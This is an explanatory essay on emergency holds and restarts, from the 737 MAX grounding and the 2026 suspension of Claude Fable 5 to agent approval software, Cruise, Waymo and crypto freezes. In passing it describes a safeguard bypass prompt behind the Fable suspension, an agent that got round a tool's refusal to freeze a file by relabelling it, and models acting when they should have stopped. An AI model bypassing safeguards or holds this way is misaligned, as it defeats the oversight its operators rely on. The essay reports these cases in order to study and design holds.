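In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose a mild interim measure, reminding pilots how to respond and letting the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA's own analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year life, or about one every three years. On that estimate a few months of flying looked tolerable, but the second crash came less than five months after the first.

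China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA's order let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing, because an airliner can't stop safely until it lands. The order set no date for the planes' return. Regulators required a repair instead, and the FAA lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified what each plane needed before it could fly again. The requirements included new flight-control software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a trial flight. Pilots also had to complete new training.

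Perez points out that the return did not depend on the accident investigators finishing their work. The same was true of the Boeing 787, which the FAA grounded in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system using an approved method. The modification included an enclosure designed to contain a battery fire, so it protected the plane regardless of what caused a fire.

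This is a useful model for an AI that its operator has suspended. Suppose the department quarantines the reservoir AI because it may have favoured the farmers. The department could return control once a separate controller rejects any release above a fixed limit, even if nobody has established whether the AI was biased, because the limit protects the authority in either case.

The drilling moratorium of 2010 went less well. That April, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and began a months-long spill. In May, the Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore, which supplied ships to the industry, and other companies sued, and in June a federal judge blocked the order. He called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", and faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous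 as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one with the same effect. The judge treated this as contempt of court. An appeals court disagreed, because he had blocked only the first order and had not barred the department from issuing another.

The department lifted the second moratorium that October but approved no new well of the kind it had covered until the end of February 2011. By then some rigs had left the Gulf. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt, and Perez cites an estimate that the region lost roughly 60,000 jobs. A federal estimate from September 2010 was 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, all lost temporarily. The spill and the stricter safety rules that followed would have reduced drilling anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the moratorium caused. Either way, lifting it could not bring the rigs back. A holding action that looks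 reversible can have irreversible effects if people and equipment move elsewhere while it lasts.

The two cases differ mainly in what the suspended things had in common. Every 737 MAX had the same automatic system, so two crashes were evidence about the whole fleet, and one set of repairs could fix it. Rigs differ in their equipment and crews, so one rig's failure is weaker evidence about the others. But the rigs shared the ships and equipment for containing a large spill. Most of these were already at the blown-out well, so a second blowout anywhere in the Gulf would have been much harder to control. This was a better reason for a general halt than the suspicion that all rigs were unsafe, and it would have stopped applying when the equipment became free. An operator who suspends a whole class of AI systems should name the fault or scarce resource they share, and make the restart depend on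 fixing the fault or freeing the resource.

### Rules that limit a provisional measure, and rules that entrench it

A regulator that does not want to decide can leave a temporary measure in place indefinitely. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a rule against this in its agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement. A country must normally base restrictions in these fields on a scientific assessment of the risk. Article 5.7 lets it act provisionally without one if

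- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- it bases the measure on the pertinent information available;
- it seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment;
- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The country must meet the first two conditions to adopt the measure and the last two to keep it. In 1999, WTO judges applied the rule to Japan, which required exporters to test their pest treatments separately for each variety of certain fruits. They held that a reasonable period depends partly on how hard the missing information is to obtain. Japan could have obtained it fairly easily, so about four years without a review was too long.

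Article 5.7 thus makes the right to keep waiting depend on an effort to learn, as the theory of option value would suggest.

A hold can also exist without anyone ordering it. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would try to block new approvals of genetically modified crops until the European Union had rules on labelling and traceability. An approval needed 62 of the member states' 87 votes, and these five countries had 30, enough to block one. The European Commission could have pushed deadlocked applications forward but did not, and approvals stalled until 2004.

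The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified crops in the WTO dispute *EC–Biotech*. In 2006, the panel found that the EU had operated a moratorium in practice from June 1999 to August 2003, which caused undue delay. Whether a delay was undue depended on the reason for it, not just on its length. The panel did not accept waiting for better legislation or general appeals to scientific uncertainty as sufficient reasons. A cautious authority can refuse an application or approve it with conditions, but it has to decide. The panel took no position on whether the crops were safe.

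Six member states had also banned particular crops that the EU had already approved, and the EU defended these bans under Article 5.7. The panel rejected the defence because the EU's own scientific committees had assessed those crops, so the evidence was sufficient. An interim measure can therefore lose its justification once someone completes the missing assessment, even if the result is unwelcome.

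At the reservoir, anyone who wants to extend the hold past day 30 should have to state what information is missing, who is collecting it and when it will arrive. If the only reason is that the panel would rather not choose, the extension is a ruling for whichever side the hold favours.

Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, when a national authority finds that an AI system poses a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it gives the operator at most 15 working days to correct the problem, withdraw the system or recall it. If the operator fails to act, the authority imposes provisional measures, such as a ban or a recall, and notifies the Commission and the other member states. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the measure is deemed justified if neither the Commission nor any other national authority objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions.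 If one of them objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

Under this procedure, one country can act quickly, the others need not vote on every case, and the operator eventually knows its legal position. But an authority may stay silent because it agrees, because it has no staff to examine the system, or because nobody uses the system in its country. The rule treats silence as assent in all three cases. The operator keeps its rights to be heard and to appeal, but its objection does not prevent the measure from being deemed justified. Unlike Article 5.7, the three-month rule does not require anyone to gather further evidence.

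An older railway rule treated silence more cautiously. Railway workers used to clip small explosive charges to the track to warn drivers of a stalled train ahead. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required a driver who set one off to stop, then go on cautiously, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The driver had to remain cautious even though the silence did not establish whether there was a train ahead.

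| Rule | What happens if nobody does anything |
|---|---|
| US temporary restraining order | It ends, normally after 14 days |
| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | The measure continues, but other countries can challenge it |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | The measure counts as justified after three months |
| 1898 railway rule | The driver goes on treating the line as dangerous |
| Proposed licences built into AI chips | The chip stops working until someone renews its licence |

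A waiting AI can reasonably let a hold continue for a few days if nobody responds, but it should not treat silence as the panel's answer. If the claimants and the panel have not responded by the deadline, it should report that nobody has decided and say what it will do next.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government suspended an AI system already in wide use. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but added classifiers, programs that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

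According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available. The Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

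The order's effect was much broader than its requirements, because Anthropic had no way to carry out only what it required. By contrast, when the US road-safety agency recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their automatic steering, Tesla sent the cars a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and all of them stayed on the road. How much disruption an emergency hold causes thus depends heavily on the controls that someone has built beforehand. If the reservoir has one valve for both the canal and the town's hospital, nobody can cut off the canal alone, so someone needs to fit a second valve before a dispute begins.

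The suspension also affected businesses whose software called the models automatically. National Law Review advised them to check which of their internal tools and customer systems connected to either model, and what fallbacks those would use. A firm without a tested fallback to an older model could lose a service on a Friday evening because of a dispute it had no part in. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service when an AI system they rely on stops.

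Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic. The government cited national security but has not published the order or disclosed a specific finding. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details and that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that the company said it had received only a spoken description of one narrow method, asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models.

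If that account is complete, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model, while everyone else lost a great deal. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the outcome, and the government may have had evidence beyond the demonstration. The government also had an understandable reason not to publish a working bypass. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the account is complete. The parties could have shown the evidence confidentially to an expert they both accepted, but no procedure required it.

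Access returned in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government had validated it. Like the 737 MAX's return, the restart followed a specific repair that somebody outside the company had checked. But nobody had published the conditions for restoring the models, whereas airlines could read the FAA's list of repairs. The classifier also fixed only one bypass, and Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant. Another bypass could therefore lead to the same order and the same argument, with no agreement on how serious a bypass has to be to justify an order.

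That month OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Perez notes that OpenAI complied under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. Delaying a release is usually less disruptive than withdrawing one, because nobody depends on the model yet.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The Fable suspension drew attention partly because such stops are unusual. To find out how unusual, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Of the 1,480 incidents it held in May 2026, he set aside 80 to develop his method. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified the remaining 1,400 without seeing the other's answers. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

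In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the remaining 241, the stop came from the following sources.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

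Among the cases where nothing stopped the system, none was coded as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 cases, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing, and in 506 of those it was legal authority rather than technology. For systems that act with little supervision, however, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. A reservoir AI belongs in that group, so its operator should make sure that someone can physically stop the gates before addressing who may give the order.

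The 80% figure is not the share of harmful AI systems that people fail to stop, because the database covers reported events, and a stop that quietly prevented any harm is less likely to be reported. The definition of a stop is also narrow. When a security robot ran into a child in a shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots days later, but the database does not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. Yet it does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash, so the distinction is hard to follow.

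In about 80% of cases, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. But because most incidents involved no stop, coders who guessed at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time, judging by the reliability statistic Perez reports. The models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of cases. When Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed, he changed five, so their agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. The main result does not depend on how he settled the disagreements, though. Nothing stopped the system in 82.6% of the 677 incidents that the two models had coded identically.

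The finding that authority is missing more often than technology is much weaker. One coding rule counted harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, on the ground that there was no duty to remove the material. Claude cited this rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 legal cases. When Perez tests a smaller change that affects 78 cases, the legal share falls from 80% to as low as 68%. Counting all 331 as technical gaps instead, on the ground that nobody can reliably filter such content in advance, would reduce the share to 28%.

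The study also doesn't measure whether any of the stops did more good than harm, or what happened afterwards. It supports the claim that reported harms usually continue until they end on their own, but not that more systems should have been halted.

### What AI law says about preservation and restart

Perez also examined 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Of these, only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is running. California's law, for example, instead requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96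 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated.

His count of seven leaves out laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes, which often contain detailed powers to suspend and reinstate. But it includes one of the Korean laws because an order to end a violation might in practice force an operator to stop providing its system. The count is a fair measure of how little general AI law deals with stopping, but it understates the powers governments have overall.

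None of the seven fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Partial answers appear in different places, some in bills that never became law.

| Instrument | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must be able to halt "in a safe state" | What a safe state is, and how to reach it |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services | A provider that stops its service because of a major security threat must store the records | When the service may resume |
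| California's S.B. 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A developer must consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure | The order in which to shut things down |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026 | The developer must preserve the model and its operating data, and can ask for a review within 48 hours | How long the order lasts, and the conditions for restarting |

Under the EU Act, a business that uses a high-risk AI system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. At the reservoir, the equivalent mistake would be to log the order to shut the gate without checking the flow meter in the canal.

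Under Perez's proposal, an emergency order would lapse unless renewed, like a temporary restraining order. It would also state its reasons, the conditions for restarting and who may certify that those conditions are met. These terms would have helped in both the drilling and the Fable cases. Perez would require a delay between an AI's instruction and its irreversible effect, such as holding a large payment before settlement, but only where the possible harm justifies the wait. Delaying every gate movement during a flood, for example, would be a mistake.

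The water department could write its restart plan before it has to suspend the AI. After a suspension, the AI would first propose gate positions for several days while staff continued to set them by hand. If its proposals stayed within agreed limits, it would regain control of one gate at a time, starting with the one where mistakes are easiest to correct. None of this needs to wait for the panel's decision about the water, unless the panel is also deciding whether the AI should keep its job.

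## What happens when deployed systems stop and wait

Regulators deal with the few stops that make the news. Far more often, software makes an AI agent wait for someone's approval before it deletes files or sends a payment. Driverless cars and digital currencies also have built-in holds, and several have gone wrong in public.

### How software pauses an agent

Leaving an agent's program running is the simplest way to make it wait, but this works only until the computer restarts, which is likely during a wait of several days. *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?*, a guide by the software company Akka, describes how a saved pause, like the one in *Agent-First Tool API*, can survive a restart. The software keeps the agent's state in permanent storage and frees the computing power it was using, so a long wait uses little more than disk space. When the agent resumes, it does not repeat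 its earlier steps, since doing so might make it book the same pump twice.

The software also stages the proposed action by preparing the exact order without sending it. The approver reads that order and the evidence for it. The software also stores a deadline and a list of the people who may decide. The pause can then end in three ways.

| Answer | What the software does | At the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
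| Yes | Carries out the staged action and resumes the run | Opens the canal gate to the position in the order |
| No | Cancels the action and, if necessary, rolls back earlier steps | Leaves the gate alone and cancels the pump it had booked |
| None by the deadline | Asks a wider group, or lets the request expire and records that | Asks the duty officer's manager, and drops the request if she is silent too |

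A refusal can be harder to handle than an approval. Cancelling a staged order is easy because it hasn't been placed yet, but the agent may have taken other steps to prepare it, and each of those has to be reversed separately. An agent has less to roll back if it limits its outside effects before it asks.

The deadline for approval should depend on how long the order will stay sensible. If the AI bases a water release on a two-day weather forecast, the request should expire after two days, because approval on day 12 would be for a plan based on weather that has passed. The order can also include conditions, such as a minimum water level, for the gate controller to check before it moves a gate.

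Akka fixes the list of approvers when the system pauses, so later changes in permissions cannot widen it. That protects the panel if someone tries to add a farmer's cousin on day 10. But a fixed list also keeps people who have since lost their authority, and in Santos-Grueiro's experiments a fresh check at the last moment prevented unauthorised acts. The safest rule requires an approver to have been on the list when the pause began and to still hold the post when she answers.

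Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the documentation for a toolkit that developers use to build agents, describes a check that runs before each use of a tool. Developers can let harmless tools, such as one that reads files, skip the check. For the rest, the agent stops and asks, and cancels the action unless the answer is yes. At the reservoir, this setting determines who has the water for the month. Unanswered requests favour the drinking-water authority if the AI needs approval only to open the gate, and the farmers if it needs approval only to shut it.

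In the same toolkit, a user who replies "trust" approves the current action and every later use of that tool in the session. If the tool controls the canal gate, a user who replies "trust" to a request to open it by 5% for an hour has also approved opening it fully for a week. Developers can exclude tools from this option, and they should exclude gate controls.

Crashes are another problem on longer projects. In *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), the IdeaHorizon team describes a platform on which scientific agents work for tens of hours while a person looks in for a few minutes at a time. The platform saves each run at every turn, but the computer could still crash after an agent sends a job to an outside machine and before it records having done so. On restarting, the agent might send the job again, so the platform relies on a note of the agent's intention, written before the job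 goes out. A reservoir AI could likewise log that it is about to open a gate and, after a crash, compare that entry with the gauges before sending any command.

The team report several failures from their own runs, though they did not set out to measure how common these are. When a tool rejected a request to freeze a manuscript, the model got around this by saving the file again with a label that marked it as frozen. An agent could remove a hold in the same way if the hold were only a label in a file it can edit. In another run, a coordinating agent spent 47 turns checking whether a second agent should continue, which ordinary software can do with very little computation. An earlier quality check ended runs outright, and 87% of those never recovered, which is a good reason to pause a doubtful run instead of ending it.

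### What developers tell their models about waiting

The pausing software stops only the actions that someone listed in advance. For everything else, the agent has to judge when to stop, and its developer tries to shape that judgement in training. Two developers publish the instructions they use.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, first issued in this form in January 2026, treats both too much waiting and too little as faults. Its list of things that make Claude annoying and less useful includes needless check-ins during simple tasks. A companion list of faults includes taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone asks for them. On long autonomous tasks, it advises Claude to reduce the time lost to waiting by making its choices clear and reversible and by continuing to work in the meantime, and to save requests for confirmation for the moment before a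 destructive action. This resembles the best policy in Wang and colleagues' model of working while a question is pending.

Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand if she has doubts, because stopping halfway can do more harm than finishing or never starting. It also says that if Claude departs from what its users want, it should choose the most cautious option available, such as raising a concern or declining to continue. This is partly because many copies of Claude run at once and could all repeat the same error of judgement. Holds carry the same risk: if forty towns ran their reservoirs on one model that leaned slightly towards shutting gates, farmers in all forty would lose water.

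If Anthropic orders a pause, Claude should comply and may say it disagrees. The constitution calls stopping a "null action" that is rarely harmful. This claim is reasonable for a system that mostly writes text and code, but less so for one that controls a reservoir's gates.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that, to avoid misunderstanding its task, an agent should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask about those. To limit the damage from errors in carrying out the task, it should control its side effects and stay within bounds. The agent should also agree with the user on the scope of its autonomy, including when it must pause for approval. Each scope needs a shutdown timer, a time or condition at which the agent stops unless a person approves it again. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details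 themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, but the approach to waiting has probably not changed much, since the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do, along with small edits.

Neither developer wants an agent that sits idle whenever it is unsure, and both want it to take more care with effects it cannot undo. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement of the situation, while OpenAI's timer gives the user something definite to check. For a 30-day hold the timer is more useful, since an AI that misjudged the situation on day 1 may well misjudge it again on day 15.

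These documents are mainly about an agent that serves particular people, so the water department, as operator, also has to say in its own instructions that a signed ruling from the citizens' panel is binding. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the operator who deploys it and its users. It treats instructions in anything else it reads, such as an email or a document, as information that it need not obey. The panel is not one of those three, so by default Claude should treat a ruling that arrives by email as information.

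Another provision could let a claimant impose a hold. Claude may be less suspicious of an unverified message that asks it to be more careful. In Anthropic's example, a note that claims to come from the operator tells Claude not to swear, and Claude can follow it because it would do the same for any user who asked. But "keep the canal shut to be safe" only sounds cautious. It takes water from the farmers, and the AI would have no reason to obey it if it knew that the authority had written it. The AI should judge such a message by whether the real sender was entitled to ask for the hold.

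All of this describes what the developers intend. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and in the AgentAbstain experiments, some capable models acted when they should have stopped.

### What usage data show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how people were using agents built on the company's models. For the report, Claude rated a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions an agent takes through software, such as running a program or sending a message.

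About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and in 73% a human appeared to be involved. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Moderate errors in Claude's ratings could easily double or halve a share this small, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the ratings against the underlying records.

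The 73% could be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see. It could also be too high, because a person who appears to be involved may be approving everything without reading it, as the experiments on approval fatigue suggest. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, perhaps because approving each of hundreds of steps is impractical.

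Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent. When Claude stopped by itself, the commonest reasons were to

- offer the user a choice between approaches (35%);
- collect diagnostic information or test results (21%);
- clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- ask for missing passwords or access (12%);
- get approval before acting (11%).

About one in nine of Claude's stops was a request for permission. This figure does not measure how often Claude asked when it should have. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The company takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

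People changed how they supervised Claude as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is a sensible way to supervise programming, where a bad edit can usually be reversed an hour later. At the reservoir, a supervisor who steps in after an hour can shut the gate but can't recover the water that has already reached the fields.

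The waits in this study are far shorter than a month. The median Claude Code turn, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was only about 45 minutes in early January. The study measured how long Claude worked, but not how long it waited for an answer, normally from one user, or what happened in the meantime.

### Harm that no single action shows

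The most reassuring figure, 0.8%, is also limited because Anthropic could examine the sampled calls only one at a time, and effects can build up over a sequence of calls.

Even if the ratings were perfect, irreversible actions could be a small share of all actions and still occur in a large share of tasks. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so many long tasks would contain none and a few would contain several.

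A sequence of actions can also be irreversible even when each step looks reversible on its own. Suppose an agent deletes a backup while the original still exists, and later deletes the original. The file is then lost, but a rater who saw only one of the deletions could reasonably call it reversible, believing that the other copy still existed.

At the reservoir, the AI might release 0.5% of the disputed water every four hours. A neighbouring district has agreed to replace up to 10% of that water at a fixed price. Each release on its own would pass as reversible, because it is small enough for the neighbour to replace. The agreement covers the first 20 releases, which take a little over three days. By day 30 the AI has made 180 releases and released 90% of the water, and the neighbour will replace only a ninth of that.

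The remedy is to judge each act by what it adds to the total. The gate controller could keep a running count of the water released since the dispute began and refuse any release that would push the total past the replaceable 10%. This count needs no judgement from the AI, and it still works if the AI loses its memory of earlier releases or another agent made some of them.

### Cruise: when the fallback did the damage

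A driverless car cannot wait for a group to decide what it should do, so its designers give it a fallback, which is normally to stop. The fallback is meant to bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, the road-vehicle equivalent of a safe state.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

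The engineering firm Exponent, which examined the car's data for an inquiry that Cruise had commissioned, reported in January 2024 that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car was meant to clear the lane after a side impact and stay where it was after a frontal one. The sensors had briefly detected the woman's legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at an odd speed, which the software classified as a mechanical fault.

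The Cruise car did what its designers intended for a different kind of crash. Pulling over clears the lane for the traffic behind, but staying put is safer for anyone under or beside the car. Cruise had in effect settled this conflict in advance, assuming the software would correctly identify what the car had hit.

The error-cost formula shows why the assumption was dangerous. Suppose the software cannot confidently classify a crash, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is under the car, and dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. If blocking a lane counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 10 units for pulling over and just under 1 for staying put. These numbers are invented, but with the same ratio of harms, staying put is better unless the chance is below about 1 in 10,000. A car that is unsure what has happened should stay still and call for help.

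Cruise's remedy was close to this. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would remain stationary after a crash of this kind. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise had halted its driverless service across the country two days later. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, partly because of its cost, and Cruise never resumed carrying the public without safety drivers.

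The suspension was based partly on what Cruise had told the authorities. The department said company staff had not shown it the part of the video in which the car moved off again. Cruise disputed this. The law firm that ran the company's inquiry found that staff had tried to play officials the whole video, that a poor internet connection may have kept them from seeing part of it, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. If an AI's fallback action causes harm while it waits, its operator should report the harm in words and keep the complete record, because the people deciding whether the AI can resume need to know what it did after it stopped.

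### Waymo: too many questions at once

Stopping in the road can also cause trouble when nobody has been hit. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in one San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked traffic. Cruise said they stopped because overloaded mobile networks during a music festival had cut them off from its staff.

A larger failure of the same sort followed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation blacked out much of San Francisco. At its peak, the power cut affected about 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's self-driving cars stalled at junctions, some with their hazard lights flashing, and traffic backed up behind them.

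Waymo explained what happened in a statement three days later. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks the company's staff to confirm that it has assessed the situation correctly, and the staff answer but do not steer. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road for an answer. The company suspended service that evening, directed the cars to park where they safely could, and returned them to its depots in groups. It resumed service the next day. California's Public Utilities Commission said it was looking into the matter.

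A queue like this can form quickly. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute, and the cars normally send five requests a minute in total. If a blackout raises that to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. Unlike the agents in Wang and colleagues' model, a car stuck at a junction has no other work to do, and it may block an ambulance while it waits.

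Holding was the cautious choice for each car, and one car pausing for ten seconds inconveniences hardly anyone. The problem was that all of them paused together, for the same reason, when traffic was already disrupted. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its remedy was to send information about power cuts to the whole fleet, so that cars could cross dark junctions with fewer confirmation requests. It also said it would improve its emergency plans.

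The update in effect gives one answer to thousands of separate questions. If that answer is wrong, every car makes the same mistake at once, whereas staff who check each junction might notice the one where a fire engine is approaching. The best compromise is probably a general permission that expires after a few hours and excludes junctions where the car detects something unusual.

Requests from reservoirs would bunch together too. In a heatwave, farmers across a region ask for water in the same week, and in a storm, every gate's AI asks the same duty officer for a decision on the same night. An operator who plans for the average number of questions will be short of staff on the days when answers matter most. The AI's holding action therefore has to be tolerable even when nobody replies. The department can test this by having the duty officer ignore the AI during a drill.

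### The DAO: a delay written before the theft

Money is much easier to hold than water or traffic, and some digital currencies let a program hold it. These currencies run on a shared ledger, a record of ownership that thousands of computers keep in agreement. Ether, one of the largest, runs on a ledger called Ethereum. Programs stored on the ledger can receive money and pay it out according to their own rules, and no single company can reverse a payment.

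In the spring of 2016, thousands of people put about $150 million worth of ether into a program called The DAO, an investment fund whose members would vote on what to finance. On 17 June, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. The program paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the member's balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly by asking again before the first payment had finished.

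The attacker could not spend the stolen ether right away. Under the program's rules, a member who left had to move their money into a new fund, which stayed closed for at least 27 days. The rule was meant to make departures orderly, not to stop theft, but it gave Ethereum's users a few weeks to decide what to do. Meanwhile, a group of volunteers used the flaw the attacker had used to move most of the remaining ether out before anyone else could steal it.

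The first proposal was a temporary freeze on the stolen ether. Developers dropped it on 28 June, after researchers showed that attackers could exploit it to clog the network. That left a more drastic option, changing the ledger to move the ether into a program from which the fund's investors could claim refunds. Such a change is called a fork, because anyone who rejects it can keep running the old version. Supporters said the investors had plainly been robbed. Opponents replied that a ledger is worth little if a majority can rewrite it, and some argued that the attacker had only done what the program allowed.

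Ethereum had no official procedure for deciding on the fork. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87% of the vote favoured it, but the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether. The developers of the most widely used Ethereum software used the poll to choose its default setting, which operators could override. Most of the network adopted the fork on 20 July. A minority kept using the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic, and there the attacker kept the money. Both outcomes could exist at once because a ledger, unlike a reservoir, can be copied.

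The delay's great merit as a hold was that it was written before there was a dispute, so it could not have been aimed at either side. But it favoured the attacker in a deadlock. If the users had failed to agree before the waiting period ran out, the attacker could have taken the ether. The investors needed a large group to act within weeks, while the attacker only had to wait. The investors were still much better off than they would have been with no delay, because an immediate withdrawal would have put the ether beyond the reach of any simple remedy.

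### Arbitrum: a freeze that waits for a vote

Ten years later, the people in charge of another network, Arbitrum One, imposed the hold themselves. Arbitrum One processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on it for security. Holders of Arbitrum's currency vote on its rules and elect a 12-member Security Council, which can act in an emergency if nine members agree.

On 18 April 2026, attackers took about 116,500 units of a currency called rsETH, worth about $292 million, from a service called KelpDAO. According to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*, the attackers then used the stolen currency as collateral on a lending service. Some ether linked to the theft ended up at an address on Arbitrum One, and the Arbitrum Security Council froze it late in the evening of 20 April, New York time. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth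 of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) put the amount at 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million.

Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council briefly replaced the program that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. The council used a function added for the purpose to move the money to an address the attacker does not control, then restored the original program. This all happened in a single step that would either succeed completely or change nothing, so other users never encountered the altered program. Under the terms of the freeze, only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money.

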